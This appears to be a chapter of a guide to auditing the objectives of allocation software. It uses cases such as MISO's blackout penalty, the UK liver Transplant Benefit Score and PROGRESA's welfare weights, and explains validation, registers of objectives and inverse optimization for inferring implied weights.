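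### What a US grid operator charges for a blackout

Electricity markets are unusual in publishing their penalties. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid and wholesale power market across much of the central United States. Its software is designed to meet demand at the lowest cost, and it puts a price on any shortfall in supply. MISO bases that price on the value of lost load, which it defines as what customers would pay to avoid an interruption. In April 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) allowed MISO to raise this value from $3,500 to $10,000 per megawatt-hour by early fall (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*).

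At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, or $10 per kilowatt-hour, the official cost of an hour's blackout rises from $3.50 to $10 for a home that uses one kilowatt-hour in that time. The figure caps market prices, and it is also the price MISO imposes when it orders utilities to cut customers off. So the market will not pay a generator more than this, even for power that would keep the lights on.

The old figure dated from 2007. *Recent Shortage Pricing Efforts* (Hansen, 2024), a presentation for MISO, describes how MISO calculated it. Analysts took median values of $1,470 per megawatt-hour for households and $15,250 for small service businesses. They weighted these at 85% and 15%, which gives about $3,540, and proposed $3,500. MISO said at the time that this figure represented the part of the market that values uninterrupted power the least.

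By newer estimates, a one-hour outage costs households $4,337 per megawatt-hour, large businesses $29,472 and small businesses $80,965. A megawatt-hour lost by small businesses thus counts as much as almost 19 lost by households. The average depends heavily on how analysts weight the groups. If households get 35% of the weight, it is $36,889. With the 2007 weights, it is $13,639 for a one-hour outage and $8,241 for a two-hour outage. MISO's $10,000, which it calls a low-end estimate, lies between those last two figures.

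MISO also uses a second value for the same loss. Its proposal sets the price of a shortage of reserves (the spare capacity that covers sudden failures) at $35,000 times the probability of having to cut customers off, up to a limit of $6,000. If that probability is 10%, the price is $3,500 per megawatt-hour. Hansen says the $35,000 reflects the cost of cutting customers off and the role of MISO's emergency procedures. There may be good reasons for the difference, but an auditor who found only one figure would misstate what MISO thinks a blackout costs.

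The proposal also lowers the value during a long emergency, to $5,000 after four hours of cutting customers off and to $2,000 if the emergency continues for days. RTO Insider's *MISO to Limit Use of $10K VOLL During Long-duration Outages* reports that stakeholders persuaded MISO to add a limit of this kind. MISO does estimate a lower cost per megawatt-hour for longer outages, but even a 12-hour outage comes to $4,530 under the 2007 weights, so it is hard to read the $2,000 as an estimate of what the power is worth to customers. MISO says the reductions are meant to limit financial risk, a legitimate aim that the name "value of lost load" conceals.

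Local grid operators, rather than MISO's figure, determine who loses power. Hansen notes that they often cut households off earlier because the estimated value of their electricity is much lower. A measure based on willingness to pay tends to be lower for people with less money. An average for all households also does not distinguish an empty house from one where somebody depends on medical equipment.

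Operators can still change published penalties during an emergency. On September 16, 2025, a major transmission line failed and overloaded two other parts of the network. *IMM Quarterly Report* (Milton, 2026), a review by MISO's independent market monitor, describes how operators raised the top penalty for the affected limits to $8,000 per megawatt-hour, one of several measures to avoid cutting customers off. They also gave direct orders to a nuclear plant and three other large generators. Those orders continued long after the line was back and led to about $800,000 in payments. The monitor praised the operators' speed but concluded that better penalty curves would have managed the overload at a much lower cost.

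Operators can also affect prices without changing a penalty. According to Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Spring 2025* (2025), on March 10, 2025, MISO's software ran short of generation that could increase its output quickly enough. Operators can enter a manual adjustment called an offset, and offsets that matched conditions that day would have produced prices of $3,500 for 20 minutes. The offsets they chose removed the shortage price and lowered prices by roughly $3,000, which had a $71 million effect on the market. MISO agreed that the choice was not ideal. An auditor reading only the published penalties would have missed this choice, so the audit should also cover the log of manual changes.

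### A register of objectives

Public documents give the amount of MISO's main penalty, the method used to set it, and who approved it and in which month. The council could provide the same information for few, if any, of its settings. A register of objectives puts this information on one page, with a row for each choice that affects who gets what. The example assumes that a programmer wrote the councillors' minimum as a penalty of half a point and that the software sorts tied jobs by street.

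| Term and setting | Exchange rate or effect | Origin | Approved by and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options: one visit per trip from the depot | A technician cannot stay in B between jobs | Supplier's default | No record |
| Completed job: 1 point | One job in B counts as one in A but takes twice the hours | Supplier's default | No record |
| Shortfall below 20 jobs in B: 0.5 points each | One job in B counts as 1.5 in A; the target needs more than 2 | Programmer's choice | Housing committee, May 2026, for the target only; no record for the penalty |
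| Technician hours: at most 100 | One more hour completes half a job in B | Annual budget | Full council, February 2026 |
| Horizon: one day | Damage that appears tomorrow counts for nothing | Supplier's default | No record |
| Ties: street name, A to Z | A job on an earlier street beats an identical job on a later one | Database sort order | No record |
| Stopping tolerance: 5% | Any plan within 5% of the best score is acceptable | Supplier's default | No record |

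The auditor should write the second column in words a housing manager would use and test each statement on a small case before including it. If a rate depends on conditions, the auditor should note that in the row. The rate in the penalty row, for example, holds only while a job in B takes two hours. Every row should also link to the setting itself, because a register typed from memory will soon be wrong.

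A setting with a blank in the last column can still be acceptable. Sorting by street, for example, may do little harm in a week when technicians reach every job. The penalty is more urgent, because the committee approved a minimum of 20 jobs and the software delivers 10. The people with authority over the service can review the rows and then approve or change each setting.

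## Checking that the objective matches the stated purpose

The council can see from its register of objectives that its scheduler maximizes the number of completed jobs. It still has to check whether that number measures what it wants from the repair service. This check is part of what operations research, the field of building mathematical models to support decisions, calls validation.

### Kinds of validity

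*Model Validation in Operations Research* (Landry, Malouin and Oral, 1983) describes the stages of building and using a model: someone notices a problem, forms an idea of it, writes the idea down as equations, solves them and acts on the solution. Mistakes can enter at any stage, and bad data can affect every stage, so the paper distinguishes five kinds of validity. The table restates them as questions about an objective function.

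| Kind of validity | Question about the objective | Answer for the repair scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Is this the right thing to maximize? | Doubtful, because a tap counts as much as a boiler |
| Logical | Does the formula express the idea correctly? | Yes for the job count, no for the minimum of 20 jobs in B |
| Experimental | Does the solver find the best score? | Yes, to within its 5% tolerance |
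| Operational | Do the plans help tenants in practice? | Unknown, because nobody inspects the homes afterwards |
| Data | Are the inputs accurate, and do they cover what matters? | Travel times are accurate, but no field records how serious a fault is |

Programmers mostly test logical and experimental validity, which they can do without leaving their desks. A scheduler can pass all those tests and still have the wrong objective. Suppose 30 of the 80 jobs in District A and 30 of the 40 in District B are serious faults, such as a broken boiler or a leaking roof. The scheduler's usual plan completes 90 jobs but only 10 in B, so it fixes at most 40 of the 60 serious faults. Technicians could instead fix all 60 in 90 hours and spend the last 10 hours on minor jobs in A. The optimizer rejects that plan because it completes only 70 jobs. The code counts jobs correctly, and the solver can prove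 that no plan completes more than 90, but neither fact shows whether the council should maximize the number of completed jobs.

Robert Sargent's tutorials on simulation models use fewer categories. Verification means checking that the program correctly implements the model. A model has conceptual validity if its assumptions are reasonable for its intended purpose, and operational validity if its output is accurate enough for that purpose. A model that is valid for one use may therefore be invalid for another. If the council has never written down a purpose for the scheduler, an auditor can still verify the program but can't assess either kind of validity.

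Operational validity is often hardest to establish in public policy. *Decision-Aiding Models* (Gass, 1983) discusses models for policy analysis, which may forecast the effects of decisions nobody has taken yet, so there is no record to compare the forecasts with. An allocator is easier to check because it makes similar decisions every day and the results accumulate. But the organization learns from those results only if it records something other than the number the software maximizes.

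### A score for donor livers

The UK's system for allocating livers shows how a mismatch can persist through years of expert work. Until 2018 the local transplant center received the first offer of a donated liver and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, wanted a national list. In 2013 it asked a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list, according to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

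The group considered three rules besides the existing scheme. A need rule gives the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it. A utility rule chooses the patient who would live longest after the transplant. A benefit rule chooses the patient with the largest difference between survival with and without the transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation from just before the launch, reports a simulation of all four on 1,287 registrations and 629 donors from 2013:

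| Rule | Patients who died or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The group recommended the benefit rule in November 2014, although its advantage over the need rule was small. Both rules resulted in the same number of deaths, and the benefit rule's extra 75 patient-years come to about three weeks per registration. The need rule, which did not take into account how long people live after a transplant, had already achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement in survival.

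The scheme began in March 2018 and covers livers from donors who have died after a brain injury, which the British Liver Trust estimates are about half of all donor livers. Doctors at the transplant centers still choose who receives the rest. For most adults on the national list, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score each time a liver becomes available, and the patient with the highest score is offered it. At launch, the score used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor.

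NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the area between two curves over five years. One curve shows the patient's predicted chance of still being alive at each moment after receiving this particular liver. The other shows the same chance without a transplant. The area under such a curve is an expected time alive, so the definition amounts to this:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant.

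Nobody can score more than about 1,826, the number of days in five years. (Public explanations often describe the score as the difference in a patient's chance of being alive after five years, which is a similar but cruder quantity.)

The stated purpose has no such limit. The working group's instructions referred to maximum survival, and *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a medical article, describes the national list as ranked by net life-years gained. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the reason given for the limit, that five years of follow-up data were "readily available" and longer follow-up was not. This is plausible because the cancer patients whose records went into the models had joined the list between 2009 and 2012, so by November 2014 nobody could have followed any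 of them for six years.

### Why a five-year limit favors older patients

Take two invented patients, and suppose doctors know exactly how long each would live.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years alive with a transplant | 33 | 13 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 30 | 12 |
| Years with a transplant, up to the limit | 5 | 5 |
| Gain within the limit | 2 | 4 |

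Over a lifetime, the younger patient would gain 18 more years from a transplant than the older one. But the score counts only the first five years after a transplant, and within that limit the older patient gains two years more and gets the liver. Both patients would live past the limit with a transplant, so each one's score is 5 minus the years they would live without one. The ranking then depends only on who would die sooner without a transplant, which in practice makes the benefit rule the need rule again.

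Lengthening the limit would help only a little. With a ten-year limit, the younger patient would gain 7 years and the older patient 9, so the older patient would still come first. Their gains would be equal with a 15-year limit, and the younger patient would come first only with a longer one. Real survival is uncertain, and some older patients die between the fifth and tenth years after a transplant, so a ten-year limit would narrow the gap somewhat. But an organization that waits for a few more years of data to fix this kind of fault may find that the order barely changes.

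Attia, Webb and colleagues measured the effect of age in a modeling study that *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* published in May 2024. They took the ages and blood results of patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between December 2002 and November 2023, combined them with representative synthetic data, and calculated what the score would predict. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 and over:

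| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity on the UK scale (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group scored almost twice as high, although the two groups were equally ill on the UK severity scale and two international ones. The difference comes mostly from predicted survival without a transplant, where the group medians are 598 days apart. The medians for predicted survival after a transplant are only 26 days apart, so the half of the calculation that was supposed to reward long survival hardly affects the ranking.

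Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent. The researchers found no such priority by age in the United States or in Eurotransplant, the organ exchange for several European countries.

The study applied the score to patients from one unit and did not track who received livers. Its authors also warn that biases in the waiting-list data may make the score's predictions inaccurate. For example, a patient who gets a transplant leaves the waiting list, so nobody observes how long that person would have lived without one. If the predictions are right, an older patient is closer to death than a younger one with the same blood results. Putting the older patient first is then defensible if the service wants only to prevent deaths on the waiting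 list, but a mistake if it wants to maximize years of life. NHS Blood and Transplant had asked for both, and a limit adopted because data were lacking settled the conflict between them.

### Cancer and the 2022 revision

The score had another fault, unrelated to the limit. Narayanan and colleagues explain that changing a patient's record from no cancer to liver cancer, with everything else the same, raised the predicted survival without a transplant. This lowered the predicted benefit of a transplant, so the patient's score fell. In the first three years, excluding the months when the scheme was suspended because of the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) reported the problem in *The Lancet*.

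The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different groups of people. Those with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable to someone reading its coefficients, and the fault appeared only when the same patient was run through both models. A reviewer who had checked each model against its own data would probably have approved both.

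Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the scheme in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, a letter to the same journal. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed to lower mortality on the waiting list. Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) replied in the same issue. More stable livers could explain why patients with cancer, as a group, survive longer while they wait, but not why adding a cancer diagnosis to one patient's record, with the same liver results, should lengthen that patient's predicted life.

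NHS Blood and Transplant replaced the estimates behind the score on October 4, 2022, to correct the bias, but it kept the five-year limit. In April 2025, patient groups were still asking whether the change had helped patients with cancer as intended. NHS Blood and Transplant's records also mention an untested software change in September 2019 and an input set to zero in May 2023.

### The case for the scheme

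The scheme has real achievements. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, compared national records from before and after the launch and found that, in the first two years, mortality on the waiting list fell and patients survived longer after joining the list. Neither change was likely to be due to chance. Attia, Webb and colleagues, although critical of the score, also report that death rates evened out across age groups after it was introduced.

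Several contributors to Allen and colleagues' paper had helped develop the scheme. This affects how one reads the paper's conclusion that the scheme delivered on its objectives, though it is no reason to doubt the figures. It is also hard to separate the effect of the score from that of the national list, because both were introduced on the same day. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement came from better predictions of who would die without a transplant, or from reaching very ill patients in regions that had been short of livers.

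Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The pandemic disrupted transplants for part of the later period, so the range does not prove that the score stopped working.

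Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no one under 45 could score high enough to get priority for a liver, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because they had the highest score in the country. Another 285 in that age group had received livers by other routes.

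Those figures show that "impossible" is wrong, but not that younger patients had a fair chance, because they leave out how many were waiting and how ill they were. The ninety-month review counts 2,389 transplants through the score's named offers, or about 320 a year, so 133 in three years would be roughly one in seven. An auditor would need to compare that with the share of people aged 17 to 39 on the list at each level of severity. Two-thirds of the younger recipients got their livers by a route other than named offers.

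### An early warning and a late review

During the 2015 consultation on the scheme, a patient group had spotted the problem from a description of the rule, without needing code or data. Narayanan and colleagues quote its warning that "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group added that younger patients who die lose more expected years of life, and that long waits can damage careers and the chance of having a family.

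Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the developers left the five-year limit in place. They suggest that the developers may not have realized how large its effect would be, and note that even a 2024 paper on the score discussed the limit without mentioning younger patients. The simulation before the launch was unlikely to reveal the effect. Its 5,262 patient-years work out at about 4.1 per registration, which suggests that it also counted survival only within five years and so could not detect years lost after that.

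Official material about the scheme listed the inputs prominently. Narayanan and colleagues argue that people often look for unfairness in a model's inputs, although its target, the quantity it predicts, can matter more. The list included age, but readers could not tell from the list alone whether being 30 would help or hurt.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned by accident that the score would decide her priority. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She discovered how age affected the score from a web calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal against it.

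The formal review of the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) began to collect patients' views in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organizations, asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight given to age, to look beyond five years now that more data existed, and to count quality of life. (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts.) One patient described waiting more than three years for a transplant and being too ill to work by the second year. The score gives no weight to such suffering unless it also shortens life. In asking for quality of life to count, the organizations were disputing the purpose itself, since NHS Blood and Transplant had asked its working group only about deaths and survival.

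The scheme already makes one exception, for patients with certain conditions outside the main groups of liver disease and liver cancer, who have a separate list ordered by waiting time. The computer selects that list at random for 10% of the livers that reach this stage, up from the 3% planned at launch.

By September 2025 the review committee had a draft report. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to that draft, endorses these recommendations among others:

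- refine the scheme's objectives;
- stop using age as an unadjusted variable;
- include quality of life and more clinical factors in a score based on need;
- introduce an appeals process immediately;
- give patients and doctors a tool for calculating scores.

The third recommendation would bring the stated purpose closer to what the score has mostly been measuring. The treatment of age is harder to fix. Removing age from the inputs would be one way to follow the second recommendation. Two patients with the same blood results would then get similar predictions, and older patients would have less of an advantage. But the score would still leave out the 30 years that the younger patient in the example stands to gain. Narayanan and colleagues prefer to collect better data or add a constraint on the ages of recipients, although they concede that dropping age might be easier to defend to the public.

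Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored both critical studies of the score. The bulletin, which covers December 2025 and January 2026, gives no date for a new score. The allocation policy in force since October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score and lists age among its inputs. PSC Support noted the review's finding that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had never been implemented, so patients have reason to ask for a timetable.

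### When spending stands in for illness

Narayanan and colleagues call the fault in the liver score a target-construct mismatch, meaning that a model predicts one thing (the target) while its users want to know another (the construct). Their earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, describes this as one of the recurring flaws in using predictions to make decisions about people, and argues that organizations should reject the practice in many cases. Narayanan and colleagues are less opposed to it for livers, because someone has to ration them quickly and health is easier to predict than, say, crime.

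In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found the same flaw in software used in the United States to select patients for extra help with complex health problems. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its users treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. But spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

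The liver score used age as an input, but the American software did not use race, so an auditor who looked only for sensitive inputs would have cleared it. Testing its forecasts would not have revealed the problem either, because it predicted costs reasonably well for both groups. The researchers found the problem by comparing its scores with a separate measure of health, the number of chronic illnesses each patient had.

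### How to test an objective against its purpose

These cases suggest a procedure in five steps, which the council can apply to its scheduler.

1. **Name the purpose.** The owner of the service writes down what it is for, in a sentence that mentions neither the software nor the available data. For the council this might be "no tenant lives with a serious fault for longer than necessary". If there are two purposes, as there were for livers, the owner should also say which one gives way when they conflict.

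2. **Name the proxy.** The auditor copies what the software maximizes from the register, including the unit and the time limit. The scheduler's proxy is "jobs completed today". "Survival" would have been an incomplete entry for the liver score, whose proxy is "days alive in the next five years".

3. **List who is misjudged.** For which people do the purpose and the proxy come apart? In the repair example they include a tenant with one serious fault, whose neighbor's three small jobs count for three times as much, and a tenant whose technician closes a job without curing the fault. The auditor should put the question to tenants too, and keep a written answer to each problem they raise.

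4. **Simulate a population.** The auditor invents a few hundred cases that include everyone on that list, then changes one characteristic at a time and records how the outcome moves. Before running the software, someone who knows the service should write down which way each change ought to push the result. Adding cancer to a patient's record would have failed this test at once. So would moving an identical repair from District A to District B, which cuts its chance of a visit from 100% to 25%. Extreme cases are useful as well, such as a 30-year-old who is as ill as the scale allows. The results need a breakdown by group, because totals like those in the liver simulation can improve while one group loses.

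5. **Compare with real outcomes.** The measure should be one that the objective does not contain, over a period longer than its time limit. For livers, that could be survival ten years after joining the list, by age, including people who never received a transplant. The council could inspect 100 randomly chosen homes in each district three months after a repair request and count those that still have a serious fault. The sample has to come from the requests rather than the completed jobs, or it will miss the tenants whom no technician visited.

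## Inferring the weights from the decisions

An auditor cannot always read the formula, because a supplier may refuse to disclose it or the written version may omit a penalty that someone added later. But the organization usually has a record of its decisions, and an auditor can work backwards from them to weights that would explain them. This approach, called inverse optimization, starts from a decision and looks for an objective, or constraints, that would make it the best available or close to it. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2025) reviews the methods.

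Some organizations use these methods to build software. Chan and colleagues describe a route planner for timber trucks in Sweden whose designers collected routes that drivers preferred and used them to infer how much weight to give fuel, road quality and safety. An auditor can use the same mathematics to examine a system someone else built.

### Solving the repair problem backwards

Suppose the supplier of the council's scheduler keeps its formula secret. The auditor knows the day's jobs, the travel times and the 100 technician hours, and sees that the scheduler planned 80 jobs in District A and 10 in District B. Assume that the scheduler maximizes a weighted count of completed jobs, where a job in A counts as 1 and a job in B as *w*. The auditor wants to know which values of *w* would make this plan the best one.

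Fixing A's weight at 1 sets the scale, since only the ratio of the weights matters. It also rules out weights of zero, which would fit any decisions at all because every plan would tie. (The auditor could instead make the two weights add up to 1, which would change how the answer looks but not what it means.)

The auditor could compare the observed plan with every other possible plan, but large problems have too many. For a linear problem there is a shortcut called complementary slackness, which uses shadow prices. The observed plan is optimal if the auditor can find a price for each limit such that:

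- no price is negative;
- any limit the plan does not reach has a price of zero;
- the weight of each kind of job in the plan equals the total price of what one such job uses up.

The observed plan uses all 100 hours and does all 80 of A's jobs, so both of those limits can have a price. It leaves 30 of B's 40 jobs undone, so the limit on B's jobs has a price of zero. Write *h* for the price of an hour and *c* for the price of the limit on A's jobs. A job in A uses one hour and one of the 80 available jobs, while a job in B uses two hours. The third condition then gives:

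1 = *h* + *c* and *w* = 2*h*.

So *h* = *w*/2 and *c* = 1 − *w*/2. Neither price is negative as long as *w* is between 0 and 2, so every weight in that range fits. An implied weight is a weight, or range of weights, under which the observed decisions would be best.

This range is too wide to be much use. A council that gave almost no weight to B's tenants would have produced the same plan as one that valued each repair in B as much as nearly two in A.

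### Why a longer log may not help

More days of records narrow the range only if an input that affects the range changes. Suppose the council's technician hours fell from 120 to 84 over a year while a job in B still took two hours. The scheduler would have filled A first every day, and each plan would give the same range of 0 to 2.

The auditor has to vary the time a job in B takes. If it takes *t* hours, the optimizer fills A first when *w* is below *t* and B first when *w* is above *t*, so each new value of *t* shows whether *w* is above or below that value.

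| Hours per job in B | Observed plan | Implied weight of a job in B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 in A, 10 in B | At most 2 |
| 1.5 | 80 in A, about 13 in B | At most 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 68 in A, 40 in B | At least 0.8 |

Together, the three days put *w* between 0.8 and 1.5. (The second row assumes that technicians can finish a job the next morning.)

One day's log cannot identify a weight, and an ordinary log may not contain the variation in travel times needed to identify one. The auditor should therefore run the scheduler on chosen travel times or search the records for days when the times were unusual.

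### Plans that are not quite the best

Real records also contain decisions that fall short of the best plan, because a solver stopped early, a dispatcher stepped in or somebody entered the wrong travel time. Suppose that on another day, when a job in B again takes two hours, the plan is 76 jobs in A and 12 in B. If every job counts as 1, that plan scores 88 and the best plan scores 90, a difference within the scheduler's 5% tolerance.

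The exact method would give a seriously misleading weight for this plan. The plan uses all 100 hours but finishes neither district's jobs, so it can be optimal only if moving hours between the districts doesn't change the score, which happens only when *w* is exactly 2. The auditor would report that a job in B counts double, when 2 is the number of hours such a job takes. Chan and colleagues describe the general problem that some methods can only return weights that copy the proportions in a constraint, so a small change in the data can cause a large change in the estimate.

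The remedy is to accept weights that make the decisions nearly optimal. The auditor can measure the error as the gap between the observed plan's score and the best possible score. If the auditor allows a shortfall of 5%, the plan of 76 and 12 fits any *w* from 0 to about 2.2. This range is wide because the plan provides little information about *w*.

Another measure is the distance between the observed plan and the nearest best plan. For 76 and 12, that distance is about 4.5 jobs for every *w* below 2 and zero at exactly 2, so minimizing it again gives the wrong answer. According to Chan and colleagues, distance-based estimates converge on the right weights with enough data and under suitable conditions, but they are often hard to compute. For a linear problem, finding the weights with the smallest shortfall in score is a linear program.

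With several days of records, the auditor looks for the weight with the smallest total error. Suppose the scheduler fills A first on a day when a job in B takes one hour, which implies that *w* is at most 1. On another day a job in B takes 1.25 hours and the scheduler fills B first, which implies that *w* is at least 1.25. No weight fits both days. With a weight of 1, the second day's schedule scores 6 points below the best, and with a weight of 1.25, the first day's schedule scores 5 points below. The method picks 1.25, but the errors are so close that the auditor should report the whole range from 1 to 1.25 and find out what happened on those two days. Some versions of the method ignore a chosen share of the worst-fitting decisions so that a single odd day doesn't distort the estimate.

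### Freeway routes in California

Economists inferred agencies' priorities from their decisions long before councils bought scheduling software. In 1965 a graduate student at Berkeley was studying where California's highway department had chosen to put freeways, and asked the economist Daniel McFadden for help. McFadden finished solving the problem in 1968, according to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*.

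McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, developed a method for inferring an agency's values from its choices between separate alternatives, such as possible routes for a highway. Suppose an agency pays $2 million extra for a route that spares 100 homes. It is acting as if sparing a home were worth at least $20,000. If it then refuses to pay $5 million extra to spare 100 similar homes elsewhere, the implied value is at most $50,000.

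McFadden tested what kind of cost-benefit calculation fit the California routes, what value the agency implicitly put on indirect costs and benefits, and whether political factors influenced its choices. The paper describes the agency as behaving "as if" it followed the inferred rule, which leaves open whether any official thought in those terms.

Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, used similar reasoning on California's high-speed rail line, which voters approved in 2008. They estimated how strongly support for the line depended on the economic gains expected in each voter's area, then compared the planned network with alternative designs. The planned network was consistent with planners who cared a great deal about winning votes. Planners who ignored politics would have put stations nearer to the dense metropolitan areas, where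 votes were harder to sway. These inferred priorities may be wrong if the model of who would gain from each station is wrong.

### Favored, or helped more?

Benefits matter in the repair example too, because *w* combines how much good a repair does with how much value is placed on the tenant's welfare. Suppose *w* is between 0.8 and 1.5, and an inspector finds that the average repair in B prevents twice as much harm as one in A. Dividing by two gives a weight of only 0.4 to 0.75 on the welfare of B's tenants. Without the inspector's finding, the council might have seemed to treat the two districts about equally.

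Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, separated the two parts for PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997. It paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, on condition that children went to school or the family saw a doctor regularly. Within poor communities, the program ranked households by a poverty score. In the researchers' model, the value of paying a household is:

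welfare weight × (weighted effects on outcomes + a fixed value for receiving the money).

The welfare weight depends on household characteristics, such as income and size. The outcomes are consumption per person, children's sick days and missed school days. Apart from random error, one household should rank above another if paying it has a higher value.

The researchers first estimated how much each household would gain from the program. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998 and the other 186 waited until 2000, so the researchers could attribute differences between the two groups to the program. Comparing recipients with other families would not have isolated its effect, because recipients were selected for being poorer. On average, the program raised consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced children's sick days, with little effect on school absences.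 The researchers also estimated how these effects varied with a household's characteristics.

They then searched for the weights that made the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely. This step needs some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much the policy values its welfare. Otherwise, welfare weights alone could explain any pattern in the ranking. The researchers used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, assuming that the policy would not value a child more or less because of them.

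The table shows how each characteristic affected the ranking, followed by the implied welfare weights. It also includes a revised score that Mexico adopted in 2003 and a 2023 survey of Mexican residents. The figures are on a logarithmic scale, so zero means no special treatment and 0.1 means about 10% more.

| Characteristic | Effect on 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' weight, 2023 |
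|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the household head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Indigenous households ranked well above similar non-indigenous households because they gained much more from the program, especially in consumption. Once the researchers accounted for these larger gains, the rankings implied that a benefit to an indigenous household counted for about 84% of the same benefit to a similar non-indigenous household. If the program had weighted all households equally, the effect of being indigenous on a household's ranking would have been 1.987 instead of 0.606.

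The negative sign is less certain than the finding that the ranking exaggerated the favoritism. An earlier draft, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), estimated the gains with a different technique and put the weight 11.7% below that of other households. But in the 2025 paper, the weight becomes positive if the model measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or uses only households' eligibility instead of the full ranking. Either way, it is still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest.

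The method also gives weights for outcomes. Policy documents stressed relieving poverty and improving the health and education of poor children. Yet about 55% of the program's implied value came from simply paying the money and about 45% from higher consumption, leaving less than 1% for health and schooling. The estimates for health and schooling are too imprecise to prove that the designers were indifferent to them, but they give an auditor good reason to ask how the score was supposed to serve those aims.

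In the 2023 survey, researchers asked 429 residents to choose between hypothetical households. They gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others, contrary to the 1999 score but almost exactly in line with the 2003 revision. The residents also cared much less about the education of the household head than either score implied. Opinions in 2023 cannot establish what Mexicans wanted in 1999, but a comparison like this gives officials specific differences to discuss.

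Björkegren and colleagues call this kind of study a value audit. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) suggests that a local charity could do one on a proposed vaccine allocation without the policymakers' permission and take the results to a public hearing. The hard part would be getting good estimates of who benefits, since few charities can run a randomized trial.

### Probing with invented cases

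Sometimes an auditor can enter data into a system and see the result but cannot look inside. This is better than having only a log, because the auditor chooses the inputs. For example, the council might have a test copy of its scheduler, and the UK's liver score has a public calculator. With a few well-chosen trials, the auditor can measure how much each characteristic counts.

The scheduler's *w* is somewhere between 0.8 and 1.5, so the auditor invents a day when a job in B takes 1.15 hours, the middle of that range. The scheduler fills A first, so *w* is at most 1.15. The next test uses the middle of the remaining range, 0.975 hours, and the scheduler fills B first, so *w* is at least 0.975. In a third test, at about 1.06 hours, the scheduler fills A first again. The three tests narrow the range to between 0.975 and 1.06, which fits a formula that counts every job equally. Each further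 test would halve the range again.

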